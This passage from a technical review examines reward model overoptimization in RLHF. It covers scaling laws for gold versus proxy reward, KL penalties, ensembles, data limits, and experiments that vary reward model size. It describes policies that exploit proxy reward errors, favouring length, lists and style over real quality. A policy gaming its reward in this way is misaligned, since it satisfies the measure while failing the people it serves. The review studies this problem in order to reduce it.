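|---|---|---|---|---|---|
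| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.54 |

Lowering $\beta$ by a fifth nearly triples the KL divergence at the peak and raises the peak by about a third.

The last three columns show how OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings could both be right. At a KL divergence of 1, the two imaginary reward models produce equally good policies. At 4, the better reward model's policy is ahead by only 0.14, which a small human evaluation could easily miss, but at 50 it is ahead by 1.38. With $\alpha$ fixed, the gap between two reward models is the difference between their $\beta$ values times $d\log d$, so it widens with distance beyond a KL divergence of 1.

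The law also implies that gold reward falls back to the starting policy's level when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$. Whatever the coefficients, $d$ is then $e$ times as large as at the peak, and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it reaches $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum score, but that is the value of $d$ at the peak.) With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, gold reward would peak at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, which takes about 150 samples. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak reward and the value of $d$ at the peak, a much weaker effect than the exponential one in PPO. In the best-of-n fits, though, $\alpha$ also changes with reward model size.

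KL values can't be compared directly between the two methods. PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it also moved further before overoptimizing. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting the reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more similar, and PPO reached a higher peak.

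A later calculation supports the finding that PPO uses KL inefficiently. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) estimated the highest reward that any policy could earn at each KL divergence, for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to this limit everywhere. PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it, even in the best runs from an extensive hyperparameter search.

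### Data, validation loss and policy size

With the proxy fixed at 12M parameters, training on more comparisons led to higher gold reward and less overoptimization, although the coefficients varied less regularly than they did with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes stayed close to chance, which corresponds to a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. Making four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one only reduced the loss from 0.686 to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655.

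Larger proxy reward models improved faster above this threshold but didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach it. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's internal findings and may be an artifact of their setup.

Larger size and more data both help, perhaps only because they make the reward model better at predicting held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss lead to equal gold reward at best-of-1,000, regardless of their size. But small differences in validation loss are a poor guide to which reward models will be overoptimized. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five 44M reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Under best-of-n, the one with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, while some with lower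 losses did.

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters, trained against the same proxy. The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The result held for a 12M proxy and a 3B one. The researchers tested only two policy sizes and acknowledge that a closer look might reveal trends they missed.

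### The KL penalty as early stopping

In a separate set of PPO runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2B parameters each. A penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. Policies trained with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made them settle at an earlier point on it, as stopping the run early would have done. The researchers caution that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

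If it holds, reward model size determines the curve, and reward scale should mostly determine where on the curve a run ends up, because larger rewards act like a weaker penalty.

Results with human preference data fit this picture. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran PPO with reward models of 220M, 770M and 3B parameters and a range of KL coefficients. A still larger reward model, trained on the same human comparisons, scored the resulting policies. For a helpful assistant, the average scores were:

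| KL coefficient | 220M reward model | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.51 | 2.32 |

Reward model size makes almost no difference under the strongest penalty. Under the weakest penalty in the table, the 3B model produces the best policy of all and the 220M model the worst. The best penalty coefficient halves with each step up in size, from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025. Testing the three sizes at only one coefficient could therefore show anything from a negligible effect to a very large one.

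Differences in reward scale are probably not the main explanation for this table. They could produce a similar one, because a given coefficient is less restrictive when a reward model's scores are more widely spread. But picking the best of 32 answers raised each reward model's own score by a similar amount, between 1.56 and 1.71, so their scales seem to be close.

The judge may overrate all of these policies because it learned from the same comparisons as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model, to judge the policies trained with 3B reward models, and found more overoptimization than with the trained judge.

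### Two kinds of error

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients using Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They distinguish several ways this can happen.

The simplest is noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean 0. Among answers with a proxy score of $\hat{x}$, the average gold score is

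$$\hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, this fraction is 0.8, and a gain of 5 in proxy reward corresponds to a gain of 4 in gold reward. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart. It makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward, but doesn't make it fall. They interpret the difference between the proxy reward's slope and $\alpha$ as the size of this effect.

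Gao and colleagues explain the fall by extremal Goodhart, in which the reward model scores answers unlike any it trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favor length without limit. A policy trained against it will then write answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. In other experiments, OpenAI's researchers had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to such failures, so they interpret the smaller $\beta$ of larger reward models as a sign that these models score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

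This account is plausible, but the experiments don't test it separately. Larger proxies should also have less noise, which should raise $\alpha$, yet $\alpha$ barely changes across the PPO fits. The PPO law is least reliable near the starting policy, where the noise effect should dominate, so its coefficients may not separate the two kinds of error well.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show why a few large errors can do so much damage. In the formula for the optimal policy, the proxy's errors are in the exponent along with the reward. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its probability by about 148 relative to accurately scored answers, and overrating it by 1 multiplies it by about 22,000.

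Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if developers retrained the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy moved. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in each. Then the total gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

The extra term $\beta d \log k$ reduces the damage from unfamiliar answers but does not change the $\alpha$ term. Each additional round increases it by less than the round before.

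Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this for four rounds of PPO with a 410M policy and a 7B gold model. Overoptimization decreased with each round but didn't disappear, and for most versions the gains faded after about three rounds. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best by a wide margin. These results broadly agree with the formula but don't strictly test it. The formula assumes constant coefficients, while the reward models became more robust over the rounds.

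### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

The gold model is itself a proxy, because it imperfectly predicts the choices of InstructGPT's labelers, and those choices imperfectly reflect what people want. The experiments measure the difference between a proxy and the gold model, which doesn't include any additional difference between the gold model and what people want.

The gold model also resembles the proxies, since all of them are GPT-3 models with a scalar output and the largest proxy is half the gold model's size. A large proxy may therefore do well partly because it can reproduce the gold model's quirks. That would not help if people judged the outputs, so the experiment could exaggerate the benefit of size. Eisenstein and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the whole benefit is an artifact, because their reward models were trained on human comparisons, but their judge was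 also a model related to the reward models.

Real labels are also noisier. Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Gold reward under best-of-n still followed the same trends with reward model size and data. Gao and colleagues also saw similar-looking curves in the *WebGPT* setting, but they mostly used default PPO hyperparameters, and other settings could give different trends.

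### Several reward models instead of a larger one

A developer with spare memory can train the policy on the combined scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, instead of using one larger model. The models may make different mistakes, so if one scores an answer too highly, the others may not.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models that had the same size and training data but different random seeds, using a 1.4B policy and a 7B gold model. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement (half the variance in the runs below). The last two are conservative, because an answer that one model overrates gets a low score if the others disagree.

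The table shows how often each ensemble's PPO policy beat policies trained with a single reward model, according to the gold model. All the reward models were trained on data with 25% of the labels flipped.

| Size of each reward model | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7M | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 44M | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3B | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no benefit. The conservative ensembles help at every size, and they help the 1.3B models at least as much as the 7M ones, so the benefits of ensembling and of larger models seem to add up.

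Ensembles also needed a smaller KL penalty. With 44M reward models, a conservative ensemble and a KL coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimization without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the final policy was significantly worse.

Coste and colleagues trained the 1.3B runs for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000 because policies improved more slowly against the larger reward models. At 3,000 steps, the advantage of ensembles was harder to see. Comparing reward model sizes after a fixed number of steps can therefore confuse how quickly the policy changes with how good the reward model is.

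These results don't settle whether five small models are better than one large one. The measurements by Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough comparison. The table below takes each setup's best score over all the KL coefficients they tried, for ensembles that average five models:

| Reward model | Total parameters | Helpful assistant | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 220M | 0.2B | 1.43 | −0.40 |
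| Five 220M | 1.1B | 1.75 | −0.34 |
| One 770M | 0.8B | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| Five 770M | 3.9B | 2.29 | 2.04 |
| One 3B | 3B | 2.32 | 1.73 |
| Five 3B | 15B | 2.65 | 2.37 |

A single 770M reward model beats an ensemble of five 220M models on both tasks, and by a very large margin on summaries, although it has fewer parameters than the five combined. A single 3B model and an ensemble of five 770M models are about equal on the assistant task, but the ensemble is better on summaries. A larger model therefore looks like the better use of parameters when the individual models are very weak, but an ensemble can compete once they are reasonably good.

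For the ensembles in this table, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and built one reward model on each. This takes more compute than pretraining one model and varying only the fine-tuning, but ensembles built that way did worse in most cases. Reward models with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake that they all make.

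Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared many mistakes. In the training data for the assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After PPO with an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. All five reward models gave these habits high scores, and a penalty for disagreement has no effect when the scores agree.

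Monteiro Paes and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. As an ensemble of independently trained reward models grows, the gold reward of the optimal policy approaches that of a policy trained on the models' expected score, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. This limit is as good as training on the gold reward if the models' errors average out to zero, but the policy inherits any bias the errors share, however many models the ensemble has.

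When the reward models' errors do differ, an ensemble may not need full copies of the network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimization* (2024), PPO policies trained against a single 1.3B reward model with three output layers reached a gold reward similar to that of policies trained against three separate 1.3B models.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law that combines the number of comparisons with the KL budget, the largest KL divergence the policy may reach.

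The theory assumes a large pool of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The starting policy contains no information about the rewards, so all of it must come from $M$ comparisons.

The KL budget $K$ limits any policy's gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. When rewards are normally distributed, the optimal policy reaches this limit, so its gain grows linearly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

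The data set another. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer. Even a policy that always picked the best of those $2pM$ could only gain the maximum of that many normal draws, which grows like the square root of a logarithm. Together the two limits give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

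Aouad and colleagues also describe a method for choosing comparisons that comes within a constant factor of this bound, and they show that the same rate holds when the labels are noisy.

If $p = 1$, the maximum gain is $3.9\sigma$ with a thousand comparisons and $5.4\sigma$ with a million, an increase of only 38%. The largest KL budget worth using rises from 7.6 to 14.5, and exceeding it adds risk with no possible benefit. The bound applies however one extracts information from the comparisons, so it doesn't depend on reward model size. A larger reward model can bring a policy closer to the maximum gain without increasing that maximum.

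Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached with best-of-n, for $n$ up to 8,192. For the 0.6B proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, $\sqrt{M}$ 80% and $M$ 57%. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted the 0.6B results slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The data therefore support very slow growth but only weakly favor $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$, although the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ was stronger with the two larger proxies.

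The researchers always used 300 comparisons per prompt and added data by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, had only two prompts. Some of the benefit they attribute to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts.

They also didn't train any policies. They tested best-of-n, and they tested the optimal-policy formula by reweighting answers they had already sampled. The ceiling also applies to PPO, but PPO gains less reward per unit of KL divergence than either of these methods. A KL budget of $\log M$ would therefore probably stop a PPO run too early.

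## Two tests from 2024 of a larger reward model on a fixed policy

Gao et al. and Eisenstein et al. both used a reward model as the judge, which may have favored the larger reward models. In 2024, two research groups instead tested reward model size mostly on benchmarks with checkable answers, such as math problems and programming exercises. Each group kept the policy the same and replaced its reward model with one roughly four or five times as large.

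### From 13B to 70B

Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a 13B policy with PPO against four reward models in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). The policy and the reward models all started from Tülu 2, a family of fine-tuned Llama 2 models. Two reward models had 13B parameters and two had 70B. At each size, one was trained on UltraFeedback, about 61,000 comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings, and the other on a mix of UltraFeedback and five more datasets, about 260,000 comparisons in all.

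The researchers first measured the reward models directly, using RewardBench and best-of-16. RewardBench measures static accuracy, the share of fixed preference pairs that a reward model orders correctly. In best-of-16, each reward model selected from the same 16 answers from the starting policy. The researchers then ran PPO and tested the resulting policies on 11 benchmarks, including GSM (grade-school math problems) and AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the policy's answers with another model's.

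| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16, average | PPO, GSM | PPO, AlpacaEval 2 | PPO, average of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 51.0 | 46.0 | – | 56.8 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

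(The paper's scores on individual benchmarks give a best-of-16 average of 59.6 for the 70B mix model, a point lower than the published average.)

With UltraFeedback data, the larger reward model raised the best-of-16 average by 4.2 points but the PPO average by only 0.6. With the mix, it raised the PPO average by 0.2. Extra data helped the policy even less. At 13B, it raised the RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy was slightly worse, an early sign that static accuracy predicts PPO results poorly.

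Ivison and colleagues attribute the overall gain mainly to GSM, where the policy trained with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model scored five points higher than the one trained with the smaller model. With reward models trained on the mix, the larger size added only half a point on GSM but almost six points on AlpacaEval 2. The math gain therefore seems to depend on the preference data as well as on reward model size, though chance could explain part of the difference between the two GSM gains.

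Each score comes from a single run, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. Two details in the paper suggest how noisy the scores are. In a separate experiment on batch size, the baseline has the same setup as the policy trained with the 13B UltraFeedback model, but averages 61.7 instead of 62.2. That 0.5-point gap, with no intended change, is nearly as large as the 0.6-point gain from a reward model five times the size. The GSM scores are also all whole or half numbers, as they would be on a test of 200 questions. If so, the five-point gain is ten more correct answers, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

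The larger reward model came out ahead each time, which makes a real effect more likely. Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 8B Llama 3 policy, whose average was 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. Reasoning improved by 3.8 points and truthfulness by 3.2, while factuality and coding fell by about a point each. Nathan Lambert, a coauthor of the paper, says in his slides *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO* (2024) that the team expected improvements across the board but saw reasoning improve and other tasks decline. In *RLHF roundup*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, he says that the 70B reward model raised some benchmarks but not others, "and not reliably".

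### What else changed with the reward model

These runs differed in more than reward model size. Ivison and colleagues initialized the critic from the reward model, so the 70B runs also had a much larger critic. They used a KL coefficient of 0.0325 with the 70B reward models and 0.05 with the 13B ones, because only the larger models had benefited from a weaker penalty in pilot runs. The comparison is fair because each size had a KL coefficient that suited it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reward model size.

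Reward scale could also have contributed. The researchers didn't normalize the rewards, and they found PPO "quite robust" to differences in the reward models' output ranges. They standardized the advantages within each batch, which removes much of the effect of multiplying all rewards by a constant. But the multiplication still changes the balance between reward and KL penalty, because the code subtracts the penalty before computing the advantages. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the rewards by about 1.5. A weaker penalty may have suited the 70B models because their scores were more reliable or less spread out.

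At least part of the benefit of a larger reward model is probably reliability. When Ivison and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient, overall performance dropped sharply with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, but held up with the 70B model and reached a higher peak. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that the best penalty was weaker for larger reward models. A larger reward model is therefore easier to tune, even where its best result is only slightly better.

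Scores on different benchmarks also peaked at different times. In a longer run with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, was highest after half a pass over the prompts, and GSM accuracy was highest after one pass. AlpacaEval 2 scores were still improving after three. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, and the reward model was trained on GPT-4's ratings, so these scores may keep rising with further optimization even when other abilities are getting worse. In pilot experiments, training beyond one pass occasionally made a run collapse entirely.

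### Matching the training prompts to the task

A policy learns only from the reward model's scores on its training prompts. The UltraFeedback prompts are mostly general, so a 70B reward model's ability to score math answers may have had little effect on the policy. Ivison and colleagues tested this by training on three sets of about 20,000 prompts each: a random sample from UltraFeedback, math questions collected from several datasets, and questions from the GSM training set.

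With the GSM questions as training prompts, both 70B reward models produced large gains on the GSM test. The best policy scored 62%, up from 46% before PPO. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse with either set of math prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, perhaps because it judged unfamiliar questions poorly. Size seems to help most when the training prompts require abilities that the smaller reward model lacks.

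This did not carry over to general training. When the researchers combined math, coding and UltraFeedback prompts into a set of about 61,000, the overall average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of the four reward models. With the Llama 3 policy and a 70B reward model, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below the 61.3 the policy scored before PPO, and the reasoning score fell by 20 points. A drop this large looks more like a failed run than a normal effect of changing the prompts, but one run isn't enough to tell.

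### From 9B to 32B

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI ran a similar comparison. They trained a 9B policy, based on the open model GLM4-9B, against 9B and 32B reward models trained on the same data, about 40% of which was general chat, 30% math and 30% code. The reward models learned from preference pairs for chat, but for math and code they learned to predict whether an answer was correct. Training them partly to check answers makes gains in reasoning more likely than training them on preference data alone.

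Hou and colleagues also removed differences in reward scale between the two reward models by standardizing the scores within each prompt's group of answers, as GRPO does, even in their PPO runs. The drawback is that the policy receives just as strong a signal when the reward model scores all the answers almost equally. Scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.02. With only two answers, the standardized rewards are always 1 and −1 unless the scores are tied, so they preserve only the order of the scores.

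The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming), GSM8K (the same grade-school math as GSM) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). The PPO results were:

| Reward model | Answers per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
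| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model adds 1.2 points to the average with four answers per prompt and 0.6 with sixteen. With four answers, it does better than the 9B model with sixteen. Sampling takes up most of the time in PPO, so using a larger reward model may well take less time than sampling more answers to get the same improvement. Hou and colleagues consider both worthwhile, but recommend stopping at four or eight answers per prompt.

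They repeated these runs with GRPO, which has no critic. The 32B reward model improved the average by about 1.6 points with four answers and 0.8 with sixteen, much as it had under PPO. So a larger critic can't be the main reason the larger reward model helped here, though it could have been in Ivison and colleagues' experiment. The two algorithms reached similar scores, but the reward rose more steadily under PPO. GRPO moved the policy further from its starting point and made its answers much longer.

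Hou and colleagues give neither error bars nor results from repeated seeds for these scores, so a difference of one point on a single benchmark would mean little. But the 32B reward model does better than the 9B one in all 16 combinations of the four reasoning benchmarks, two algorithms and two sample counts. Chance variation in policy training is unlikely to explain that. However, every comparison involves the same two reward models, and Coste and colleagues found that reward models of the same size can behave quite differently depending on their random seed. The evidence that this 32B reward model is better than this 9B one is therefore stronger than the evidence that larger reward models are better in general.

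*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) offers some support from a different training method, which collects new preference data as the policy learns. It reports better final performance with larger reward models, from 3B to 70B.

The larger reward model had no clear advantage on tasks other than reasoning. PPO with this model lowered the policy's MMLU score by one point with four answers per prompt and by two points with sixteen, while PPO with the 9B reward model left the score almost unchanged. The researchers also tested the policies on AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark, after removing its reasoning questions, and the policy trained with the 9B reward model did clearly better.

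### Why PPO gains less than best-of-n

In both experiments, a better reward model helped best-of-n much more than it helped PPO. Hou and colleagues compared the two on the average of the four reasoning benchmarks and found that PPO gained considerably less. The table shows how large the gap can be on individual tests, using scores from Ivison and colleagues' UltraFeedback reward models. It adds Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The PPO scores for Big-Bench Hard are calculated from the GSM scores and the published average of the two benchmarks.

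| Benchmark | Starting policy | Best-of-16, 13B | Best-of-16, 70B | PPO, 13B | PPO, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | 46.0 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard | 49.5 | 50.0 | 59.9 | 51.0 | 49.8 |

On GSM, PPO achieves about half the improvement that best-of-16 does. On Big-Bench Hard, the 70B reward model is far better than the 13B one at choosing among 16 answers, but the policy trained with the 70B model scores slightly lower than the one trained with the 13B model.

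Some gap is expected, because best-of-16 samples 16 answers to each test question and uses the reward model to choose among them, while a PPO-trained policy answers once, without the reward model. To match best-of-16, a 13B policy would have to learn from the 70B reward model's scores what makes an answer good, and apply that to new questions.

The policy wouldn't have to move far from its starting point to do this. Always answering as best-of-16 would requires a KL divergence of at most $\log 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.8. The difficulty is finding that policy, which fits Monteiro Paes and colleagues' evidence that PPO uses KL inefficiently.

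Better-matched prompts recover part of the loss. Training on GSM questions instead of general prompts raised the best PPO policy from 58% to 62%, closing almost half the gap to the 67% from best-of-16. But Hou and colleagues trained on plenty of math and code and still found a considerable gap, so mismatched prompts can't be the whole explanation.

Hou and colleagues suggest two other causes, inaccurate reward models and weak policy optimization. Their training curves are evidence against the simplest version of the second, that PPO failed to increase the reward. The reward rose steadily over more than 200,000 prompts, while accuracy on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then almost stopped improving. GRPO, a somewhat different optimizer, reached about the same scores.

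Inaccuracy alone doesn't fully answer the question either, since the same reward models could pick out correct answers in best-of-n. Style may explain the difference between best-of-n and PPO. Sixteen answers from one policy to one math problem have much the same style, so the choice between them depends largely on whether they are correct. PPO can also raise the reward by changing the style of every answer, which may be far easier than learning to solve harder problems. A reward model with a moderate bias towards some style could therefore work well in best-of-n and poorly in PPO. Neither group tested this directly.

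*RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to the RewardBench benchmark, found the same gap in a larger comparison. It tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling and 17 with PPO, using an 8B policy. Scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-16 results (0.87). In PPO, only weak reward models gave clearly different results. All the decent ones raised the policy's average score from 54.1 to about 60, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

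Reward models that started from a different network than the policy were an exception, and often failed to improve the policy at all, even when they were among the best on the benchmark and descended from the same Llama 3.1 base model. A weaker KL penalty didn't help. The mismatch could matter for comparisons of size, because a larger reward model can't start from the same network as a smaller policy. The 13B UltraFeedback model and the 13B policy both started from Tülu 2 13B, while the 70B model only came from the same family. If the mismatch is also a disadvantage within a family, both 2024 experiments may underestimate the benefit of size.

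### Noisy labels or biased judges

Hou and colleagues also suggest that the AlignBench result may arise because human preferences don't become easier to learn as the reward model grows, and a larger model may overfit the noise in the labels. Ivison and colleagues make a similar guess about their 70B mix model, which scored 12 points lower than the 13B one on RewardBench's reasoning questions. They suspect that noisy data from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, harmed the larger model more because it had more capacity to fit the noise.

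Random labeling errors alone seem unlikely to be the cause. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, larger reward models still gave better results. A consistent bias in the labels is a more plausible cause, because a capable model can learn it as if it were a real preference.

To study how preference learning changes with size, Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) trained the *WorldPM* reward models, with 1.5B to 72B parameters, on up to 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, using readers' votes as labels. On six tests with objectively correct answers, the 72B model kept improving with more data. The 7B model improved on some and got worse on harder ones, and the 1.5B model improved on none. On three tests of subjective preference, with labels from crowdworkers, experts and GPT-4, the 7B and 72B models did about equally well. This resembles the result of Hou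 and colleagues, who saw clear gains in reasoning and none in general chat.

The tests explain part of the missing improvement. The larger models' predictions depended less on length and formatting, while some of the people and models that labeled the tests favored long, heavily formatted answers. After Wang and colleagues statistically controlled for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B one on subjective tests, though it remained slightly behind on GPT-4's judgments. They also used both models to choose the best of 256 answers. The 72B model's choices were clearly better on Arena Hard, a benchmark whose judge is instructed to value concise answers. On AlpacaEval, they were better only after a correction for length.

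AlignBench could therefore have favored the smaller reward model's policy for its style, without any overfitting. Length-adjusted scores would help decide between the two explanations. Wang and colleagues' results also weaken the suspicion about StackExchange. StackExchange supplied by far the best training data of the three websites they compared, and their largest model made the best use of it, including on coding tests. But the two teams selected their pairs differently, so Ivison and colleagues' version may have been noisier.

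### Larger policies gained less

Hou and colleagues also kept the reward model fixed and varied the size of the policy. With the 32B reward model, a 9B policy gained an average of 4.4 points on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, while a 200B policy gained 1.9. Gao and colleagues had also found that the larger of their two policies started higher and gained less.

A strong policy has less room to improve, but a rough calculation suggests that this doesn't fully explain the 200B policy's smaller gain. The 9B policy started with an average of 32% on these benchmarks, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. For 1.9 points to be the same share of the 200B policy's errors, that policy would have had to start at about 71%, a very high average for a chat model on these three benchmarks in 2024. The errors that a strong policy still makes are presumably harder to fix, though, so an equal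 share may be too much to expect.

Another possible cause is that a 32B reward model can't reliably judge a 200B policy's answers, although the gains also shrank when the reward model had 200B parameters. A larger policy can still end up better despite a smaller gain. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), larger policies reached higher quality than smaller ones trained with the same 4B judge when the judge gave its verdicts without written reasoning.

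## NVIDIA's reward models from 7B to 72B: which training runs stayed stable

The 2024 experiments compared finished policies and offer little evidence on why some runs fail. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained reward models of four sizes on the same data, used each to train the same 7B policy, and reported which techniques kept runs from collapsing.

NVIDIA used GRPO instead of PPO, so there was no critic. It also took only one gradient step on each batch of answers, so the policy being updated was always the one that had just sampled them. The probability ratio in PPO's objective is then exactly 1, and clipping has no effect. NVIDIA's main recipe also has no KL penalty.

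Failures caused by a reward model's mistakes should also occur in PPO, because a PPO policy can exploit the same mistakes. They would probably occur at different step counts, since PPO's critic and clipping both affect how the policy changes. GRPO divides out each reward model's scale, so differences in scale can't explain differences between the four sizes here, although they could in PPO. These runs also had no critic, so they provide no evidence about OpenAI's concern that a 175B reward model would be a poor starting point for PPO's critic.

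### Four reward models and one policy

Wang and colleagues trained the reward models from Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of open chat models, in one pass over 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of human judgments. They generated the rest to be hard, pairing a weaker language model's answer to a prompt with a stronger model's answer to a slightly altered version of that prompt. They marked the weaker model's answer as preferred because the stronger model's answer was off-topic for the original prompt, so a reward model couldn't do well just by favoring better writing.

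Accuracy on RewardBench rose with size:

| Reward model | Overall | Hard chat questions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 91.98 | 85.09 | 95.64 |
| 14B | 93.22 | 87.72 | 96.63 |
| 32B | 93.56 | 89.04 | 97.09 |
| 72B | 95.15 | 89.69 | 98.40 |

The 72B model makes about 40% fewer errors than the 7B one. But the choice of starting network can matter as much as doubling the size. A 14B reward model built on the newer Qwen3 scored at most 91.72, slightly below the 7B model in the table.

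The policy was AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, which NVIDIA had already trained with reinforcement learning on math and code. The researchers trained it against each reward model with the same recipe and tested each resulting policy on Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges answers to difficult open-ended prompts. They calculated scores with and without style control, a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

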